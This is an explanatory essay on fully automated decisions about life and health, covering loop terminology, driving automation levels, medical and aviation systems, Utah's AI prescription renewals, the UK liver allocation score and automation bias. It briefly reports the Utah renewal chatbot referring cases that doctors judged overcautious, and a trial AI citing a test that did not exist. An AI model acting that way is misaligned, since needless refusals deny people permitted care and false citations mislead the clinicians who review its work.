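# The ethics of fully automated life-affecting decisions and the demand for explanations

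## What is a fully automated decision, and what would make it ethical?

A fully automated decision is one that takes effect without a person approving it first. Some can injure, kill or save someone, as when a driverless car brakes or a medical device adjusts a dose. Others determine whether a person gets credit, work or benefits. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these decisions people may safely hand to a machine and what explanation the machine's makers owe everyone else.

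Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless car, which brakes within a second, and a bank's software refuses someone a loan. Both decisions are fully automated because nobody approved them beforehand. The loan applicant can ask for reasons, correct a wrong income figure and contest the refusal with a bank employee. If the software made a mistake, the bank can still lend the money. But by the time anyone can examine what the car did, the cyclist is already safe or hurt, and a review can only change how cars behave in future.

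### Approving, watching and neither

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's part in such decisions in terms of a loop, an image long used in the debate on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions under which a "human-on-the-loop" weapon selects targets and delivers force while an operator can override it, and a "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon does so without any human input.

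Outside the military the terms have become loose. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use "in the loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test: could the decision come out without this person? A person in the loop works like a gate, because nothing happens until the person acts. A person on the loop works like a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. A car that wants to change lanes can operate under either arrangement, or with nobody watching:

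- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The car proposes a move to the left lane and waits. If the driver does nothing, the car stays where it is.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The car gives notice and moves over. If the driver does nothing, the lane change goes ahead.
- **Fully automated, with nobody on the loop:** the car changes lanes while its passenger sleeps, or with no one aboard.

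A car's lane change is fully automated in the sense used here even when a driver is watching, because nobody approved it. The driver may still correct it, but their chance of doing so depends on how much time they have.

Vehicle rules make the same distinction. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, separates "driver-confirmed" manoeuvres, which the car may begin only with the driver's assent, from "system-initiated" ones, for which the driver needs only enough notice to react. The driver remains responsible in both cases. The 2024 text left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, but regulators have since adopted an amendment that provides for them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024).

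Braking for the cyclist is different. Baum and Laux use emergency braking as their example of an action too fast for anyone to correct in real time, even with a driver at the wheel. The same driver may confirm lane changes, be able to override the route, and have no control over an emergency stop. The driver's role therefore depends on the decision, and calling a whole car "supervised" doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the decision that mattered.

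*Humanwashing* (2026) makes the broader objection that a loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems. In robotics, information about the result flows back to the controller. A decision system draws on many sources, and information about the outcome does not routinely return to them. The objection applies more strongly to the bank than to the car. The car's sensors register the effect of its last movement almost at once, but a bank that refuses a good borrower may never learn that the borrower would have repaid.

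A person can also approve a decision without really assessing it. European data protection law has special rules for decisions "based solely" on automated processing, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites official guidance that an organisation cannot escape those rules by fabricating human involvement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly treats a decision as in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Baum and Laux would still place that operator in the loop, because the process cannot finish without the operator's click, but they deny that clicking amounts to oversight.

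### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual classification for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, driver assistance steers the car, controls its speed or does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software of an automated driving system do all the driving within set conditions, and no driver needs to watch the road.

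At level 3 a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4 the system handles its own failures and can bring the car to a safe stop without help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. These levels describe the person's intended role, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while using driver assistance is still the driver.

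The levels describe how much of the driving a car takes over, not how automated each decision is. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving. An ordinary level 0 car can therefore make a fully automated decision on which a life depends. But a level 4 car sometimes waits for a person. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant can be in the loop for the decision to drive on because the car has already stopped, but does not steer or brake in real time and could do nothing for the cyclist.

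The "set conditions" are called the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it has approval to work. SAE International instead defines the domain as the conditions for which the maker specifically designed the system. A domain can be very narrow. One example in the SAE standard is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a level 4 vehicle is about to leave its domain, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash.

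On real roads, lane markings fade and the weather changes, so a system has to distinguish a brief disturbance from a real departure from the conditions it was designed for. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will meet only the conditions their designers foresaw. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla running on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It argues that systems need safeguards against operating beyond their intended function, and that an operator's knowledge of the limits is not enough.

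Choosing the conditions in which an automated system will operate is an ethical choice. If a company keeps its self-driving cars off icy roads, people there avoid the software's mistakes but still face those of human drivers.

### Three ways a machine can be ethical

Machine ethics is the study of how machines might act rightly, as distinct from how people should use them. The philosopher James Moor gave the field its best-known classification in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's later essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* counts even a digital watch, if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include autopilots, cash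 machines that must pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify what is ethically relevant in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

By these definitions, today's driverless cars are implicit ethical agents. A car brakes for a cyclist because engineers wrote rules to that effect or trained a network on driving data they selected. Medical devices are implicit ethical agents too. An insulin pump with a maximum dose has a safety constraint in its programming, but it doesn't represent why overdoses are bad. The same is true of the intensive-care warning system that Baum and Laux describe, which raises alerts by itself but lets a clinician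 adjust its thresholds.

A self-driving car's planner, the part that chooses path and speed, may weigh a risk to the passenger against a risk to a cyclist. But people decided beforehand how much each risk counts, and the car does not revise those weights when they lead to an objectionable result, so this weighing alone does not show that the car is reasoning about ethics. Vision-language-action models are a harder case. These neural networks take in camera images, can produce reasoning in words, and output a path to drive. Such a model may generate a statement that it is slowing down to protect a pedestrian, but this would bring it nearer to Moor's explicit agents only if the stated reason helped cause it to slow down.

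Moor thought that implicit agents were too modest a goal, since more autonomous robots would need more ethical ability. But built-in constraints have an advantage in cars, because outsiders can examine and debate them before the car reaches the road. That is much harder with judgments that a machine forms on the spot. Moor also held that competence is not enough to justify leaving a decision to a machine. A robot might be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, and that person could still reasonably prefer to choose. An ethical automated decision therefore has to be both a good decision and one that people have reason to leave to a machine.

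### Choices made before the journey

If cars and medical devices are implicit agents, people make most of the ethical choices when they design them. For a car, they decide how much room it leaves a cyclist, and how probable it must be that an object is a person before the car brakes hard. Lowering that threshold makes the car stop for more cyclists, but also for more shadows and plastic bags, and every needless stop puts the people behind at risk of a collision. Whoever sets the threshold therefore divides risk between the people in front of the car and the people behind it.

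People can also apply their judgment this way to a decision that takes less than a second. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. A person sets the limits in advance, such as the sensitivity of emergency braking, and cannot intervene during the emergency itself. Baum and Laux add that people must be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. If nobody can revise them, setting the limits is ordinary design and gives no continuing control.

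In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that the field settles too much of a system's ethics at design time. They find that most existing approaches fix ethics beforehand as rules, priority schemes or a chosen moral theory, and so assume that people's expectations are stable, alike and foreseeable. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the legitimate choices within those limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must follow aviation rules everywhere, but the right balance between good data, the neighbours' privacy and undisturbed wildlife may change with the place and the season. They want self-adaptive systems to gather people's preferences and negotiate between them while running.

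The argument suits the drone better than the braking car. A car cannot consult a cyclist in under a second, and not hitting people is a matter of hard ethics anyway. For cars, the argument applies better to slower decisions, such as how far a passenger's hurry may count against a considerate style of driving. Under the proposal, designers would still specify at design time how the system collects preferences, how it detects conflicts between them and which limits it may never cross.

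### Two meanings of "clear reasoning"

People who demand clear reasoning from a machine may be asking for a *statement of priorities* or an *explanation of a single decision*. A statement of priorities is an account, given in advance, of what a system protects first and what it gives up when aims conflict. An explanation of a single decision is an account of why the system acted as it did in one case.

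In a statement of priorities, a carmaker might say that its cars brake hard for a person in their path, even if this jolts the passengers, and never swerve onto a pavement to avoid damage to the car. An explanation of why the car stopped for the cyclist would instead cover when the sensors detected the cyclist, what path the system predicted, and why it braked rather than steered. The bank's equivalents are its lending criteria and the reasons it gives to one refused applicant.

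A statement of a system's priorities and an explanation of one of its decisions cannot substitute for each other. If a car hit a cyclist because its vision system misclassified the cyclist as a shadow, the maker's statement of priorities, however accurate, would not help explain the crash. An exact account of a crash may show that the car worked as its engineers intended, but not whether they intended the right thing. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish two questions for overseers: "was this decision acceptable?" and "is the space of permissible decisions adequately constrained?" An explanation of a single decision helps answer the first, and a statement of priorities helps answer the second.

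The usefulness of an explanation or a statement of priorities depends on its timing. The loan applicant can use an explanation of the refusal to get it reversed, which is why credit law gives reasons such weight. The EDPS likewise holds that people subject to automated decisions need explanations good enough to let them review and challenge those decisions. For the cyclist, an explanation comes too late to change the decision, though it may still help with compensation, an investigation or repairing the fault. Only the statement of priorities gives cyclists something to object to before they encounter the car.

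Either kind of account can be false, and this can be hard to spot with a single decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, but it can sound plausible even if it cites a reason that played no part.

Moor suggested judging a robot's ethical competence by asking it for justifications, because people disagree too much about ethics for a simple comparison of answers. Justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would count as evidence of competence. But an unfaithful explanation can also be persuasive. The EDPS warns that explanations that seem coherent can make a flawed model look legitimate, and describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of software. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose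 significantly less accurately. The experiment does not establish whether the explanations were faithful, but it does show why a reader's sense of having understood an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful. Researchers therefore test faithfulness in other ways, such as changing the factor that an explanation cites and checking whether the decision changes too.

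## Which decisions about life and health do machines already take alone?

Machines were making life-and-death decisions without human approval long before driverless cars. Most of these machines do one narrow job within seconds or minutes, using a few measurements. Newer medical software does a wider range of work, such as writing X-ray reports or renewing prescriptions, and usually has more time to do it.

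### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED), often found on the wall of a station or gym, lets a bystander treat someone in cardiac arrest. It reads the heart's electrical activity through pads on the chest and decides whether a shock would help. A shock helps when the heart is quivering chaotically (ventricular fibrillation) or beating far too fast from its lower chambers (ventricular tachycardia), but not when the heart has no electrical activity.

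Fully automatic defibrillators give the shock after a spoken warning. On semi-automatic models, a bystander has to press a button, so there is a human in the loop, but the button works only if the machine has already found a shockable rhythm. The bystander usually can't read a heart trace, and their main job is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

*Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* summarises the American Heart Association's standard for defibrillators. The device must recognise more than 90% of shockable rhythms (its sensitivity) and correctly advise no shock for more than 95% of other rhythms (its specificity), or 99% for a normal heartbeat. The standard allows a higher rate of missed shocks than of wrong ones because the device can catch a missed rhythm when it analyses the heart again after a couple of minutes of chest compressions, whereas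 a wrong shock can disrupt a heart that was working.

Manufacturers test automated external defibrillators (AEDs) on clean recordings of a single rhythm, but in real arrests chest compressions distort the signal. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 decisions from 285 real arrests and found a sensitivity of 94.9%. The device never advised shocking a normal heartbeat, and its specificity for other rhythms was above 99%. The study included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at its first analysis, so it can't show how often an AED initially misses a rhythm that needs a shock.

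Children's heart rhythms were harder to classify. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, the algorithm missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly classified 3 of 1,515 others as shockable. It missed only 2 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, but 4 of 6 cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia. In *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress (EMS2016)*, Betzer and Lyngby tested 14 ambulance staff and an AED on the same 20 rhythms. The staff got 93% right and the AED got all 20 right, and both took between six and seven seconds per rhythm. Twenty rhythms are too few to show which is better.

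### Insulin pumps that set the dose

A closed-loop insulin system decides every few minutes how much insulin to give. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose, software predicts where it is heading, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the dose. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still tells the pump about meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to match the rise in glucose after eating. US regulators approved the first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016.

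The wearer is on the loop while awake, because they can switch off the automatic mode and alarms warn them of low glucose. At night the pump mostly works unwatched. A six-month trial of Control-IQ, a later system, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to a sensor and pump without it. Closed-loop users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one closed-loop user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

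A sensor that reads too high can make an automated insulin pump give too much insulin, and a blocked tube can stop insulin from arriving. The wearer can't take back a dose, but can eat sugar to counter it. Because each automatic dose is small, the software can correct many errors at the next reading if that reading is accurate.

### Aircraft systems that take over from the pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, pulls up a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's projected path, and starts the recovery at the last instant. It waits that long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Its designers ranked their aims in a short list that pilots could read before they flew: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid the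 collision.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes, but may be unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. The aviation site Fighter Sweep describes a student's F-16 that was travelling at 652 knots when the system began to recover it at 8,760 feet. A fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, and most blackouts last longer than that.

In 103 Air Force test flights, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the true failure rate is very probably below one in 500. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system and it had saved four pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved in total, according to Defence Blog. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give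 a success rate.

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing put it on the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

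Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column and disable it with two cut-out switches. But Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to counter a system they had never heard of. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian crash, and that crew used the cut-out switches but still could not recover the aircraft. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once for each event, with a force that pilots can always overcome. US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

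MCAS had as narrow a task as Auto GCAS, and it responded to the sensor reading as its designers intended. The design was at fault because it let one bad sensor trigger MCAS repeatedly and relied on pilots to save the aircraft from a system that Boeing had not told them about.

### Eye screening and chest X-rays

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of both eyes and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for screening in a year, without a doctor having to check the images first.

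The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten American primary-care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after brief training, and an expert reading centre graded a separate, more detailed set. The trial's designers had set the pass marks in advance at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. IDx-DR reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and could give a result for 96% of patients.

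It therefore missed about one affected patient in eight. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly screening may catch a missed case in time, but only if the patient comes back. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. The maker has since renamed the product LumineticsCore, and US regulators have cleared rival systems. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying for autonomous eye screening in 2021.

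Software can also report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this in 2022. It issues a report only when it classes an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves every other image to a radiologist. The danger is that it misses an abnormality, because months may pass before anyone looks again.

In a study published in 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients, so its answers did not affect anyone's care. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, including all but one of the 617 critical ones. The hospitals' original reports had caught 72% of the abnormal images, although radiologists sometimes leave out minor findings on purpose. Because the software flagged images so readily, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would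 have spared radiologists about 8% of the total workload.

An AI device that performs well on old images may do worse once a hospital's scanners or patients change. In October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), a statement from the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. The commission wanted regulators to monitor such devices throughout their working life and depend less on a single assessment.

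### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The agreement listed 192 drugs and ruled out controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of treatment.

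Doctors' oversight decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors then review the renewals of the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and later check 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

Seven months into Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription refills in Utah, doctors were still approving renewals in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The renewal decisions become fully automated only once doctors stop doing this.

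The results from the first five months therefore come from a system with a human in the loop. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the software's referrals to them overcautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. According to undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

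These figures can't capture everything the chatbot missed, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not know about it. The medical profession's main objection is similar. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, said that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. He pointed to the blood thinners on the list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians likewise argued that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

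In April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It has since removed some medicines from the pilot, including one for irregular heartbeats, and tightened its requirements on health records.

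Little evidence supported the Utah system before its launch. Doctronic's proposal cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, but the Utah system doesn't diagnose patients. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals first.

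About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 80.

The system may also change after doctors have checked it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes commentary by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who warns of such "scope creep", in which vendors alter an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Agreement rates for the cautious version would be weak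 evidence of how often doctors would agree with a more permissive one.

### The UK's liver allocation score

The UK uses a published formula to share out livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. The formula has an explicit aim, yet it ranked younger patients low. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered treating the sickest first or choosing those who would live longest after a transplant, but decided to choose those who would gain the most life from one.

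When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient on the main adult list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built the score from two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. In simplified form:

Score = expected time alive with this liver − expected time alive without a transplant, both counted over the next five years only

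The patient with the highest score is offered the liver. Doctors can turn it down as unsuitable for that patient, but they can't move another patient up the list. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who found that no physician could override the decision and that she couldn't appeal it.

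The five-year limit caused much of the trouble. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 2 without and 4.4 with. Their scores are the years gained, 1 and 2.4, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would have given the younger patient thirty more years of life and the older one twelve, the formula leaves out most of that difference.

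Narayanan and colleagues point out that expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups, so it barely affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant, the "sickest first" aim the NHS had decided against. The developers capped survival at five years because they lacked data for longer periods. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would undervalue younger patients' gains.

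Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Before the change, the gap had been about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. But the scheme also had benefits. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that livers went from younger to older patients while short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across ages. That result is easier to defend if the aim is to treat the sickest first than if it is to gain the most years of life.

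The score also wrongly predicted that, other things being equal, patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it. As a result, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the case to argue for transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The model's coefficients looked reasonable, and researchers found the error only when they ran simulated patients through it. Meredith discovered the age effect in a similar way, using a surgeon's online calculator.

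A 2022 revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year cap. The NHS then began a formal review of the whole scheme. In September 2025 the patient group PSC Support responded to the draft in its *Response to the NLOS Review* (2025). The group complained that agreed adjustments had still not taken effect after more than five years, and asked for them before or alongside a planned redesign. Late that year, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, were still working on changes arising from the review.

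The table compares the cases as their makers first released them.

| Case | Time available | Can anyone undo an error? | Breadth of the task | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Seconds | A missed shock, often, at the next analysis; a wrong shock, no | One heart rhythm, shock or no shock | Tests on recorded rhythms against set thresholds |
| Insulin pump | Minutes | Partly, with sugar or later doses | One hormone, one main measurement | Clinical trials |
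| Auto GCAS | Seconds | Pilot can override a needless recovery; a crash is final | One manoeuvre | 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights |
| MCAS | Seconds | Only if the crew reacts in time | One control movement | Certification that assumed a fast pilot response |
| Eye screening | Days or more | Often, at the next screening | One disease, two answers | Trial with pass marks fixed in advance |
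| Normal chest X-rays | Hours to days | Only if someone looks again | Many diseases, but only "normal" reports | European certification |
| Utah renewals | Hours to days | Often, if someone notices before harm | 192 drugs and a patient's recent history | Company study of diagnosis, none of renewals |
| Liver score | Hours per liver | Not after the transplant | Ranking a national waiting list | Simulations on past patients |

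## Does a human reviewer make these decisions safer?

Human reviewers sometimes make a machine's decisions safer, but they also accept many of its mistakes and overrule some of its correct answers. How much they help depends on whether they have knowledge the machine lacks, how much time they have and whether they are free to disagree.

Doctors have argued hardest for human review. In a framework issued in August 2026, the American Medical Association insisted that doctors stay central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). One argument for review is that trained people notice odd-looking errors. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a physician who rejected an AI system's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. Physicians across the cases did adopt the system's useful suggestions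 for tests and safety checks. A doctor may also know things about a patient that the software was never given.

According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that AI, however accurate it becomes, cannot take on the responsibilities of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome. Experiments can test whether reviewers catch errors, but they can't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than AI.

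### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Together, the experiments gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

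To compare different tasks, they used a standardised measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On average, people and AI working together did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (pooled effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They still did clearly better than people without AI (g = 0.64).

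The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does when deciding whether to approve a prescription or a scan report. In tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.19), but there were too few of these experiments to rule out chance.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Combining them beat either one alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are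 also good at judging when to trust the AI.

These averages don't show whether a reviewer is worth having. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will be more accurate on its own patients. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who adds several harmless errors and prevents one death would appear to make decisions worse.

The pattern also holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.35). In an exploratory analysis, the combination did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The human checks on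 the agents' work were small.

In medicine, the results depend heavily on how doctors use the software. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

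Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve on that with software that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with ordinary reference materials. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it. This design removed most of the loss, but the trial gave no evidence that the doctors made the AI's answers more accurate.

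All of these doctors worked on written cases, and research on language models in medicine is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy, and the estimate was too imprecise to show a benefit or a harm.

### Automation bias

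Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

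| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. This shows that a second reader who sees the machine's answer is not an independent check on it. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

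Training in AI does not remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output. Half could consult accurate AI advice on six written cases, while the other half could consult advice with errors planted in three of the six. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case, in which a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a nerve and muscle test that the physicians had never seen.

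In one trial, physicians given flawed AI advice averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. They were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Showing the source of an answer can make automation bias worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an AI system that answered dermatology questions with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the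 difference is large, and a reviewer under pressure will probably look for the reassurance a citation gives.

People also make the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which this mistake kept AI assistance from improving average accuracy. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

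### Why watching is harder than driving

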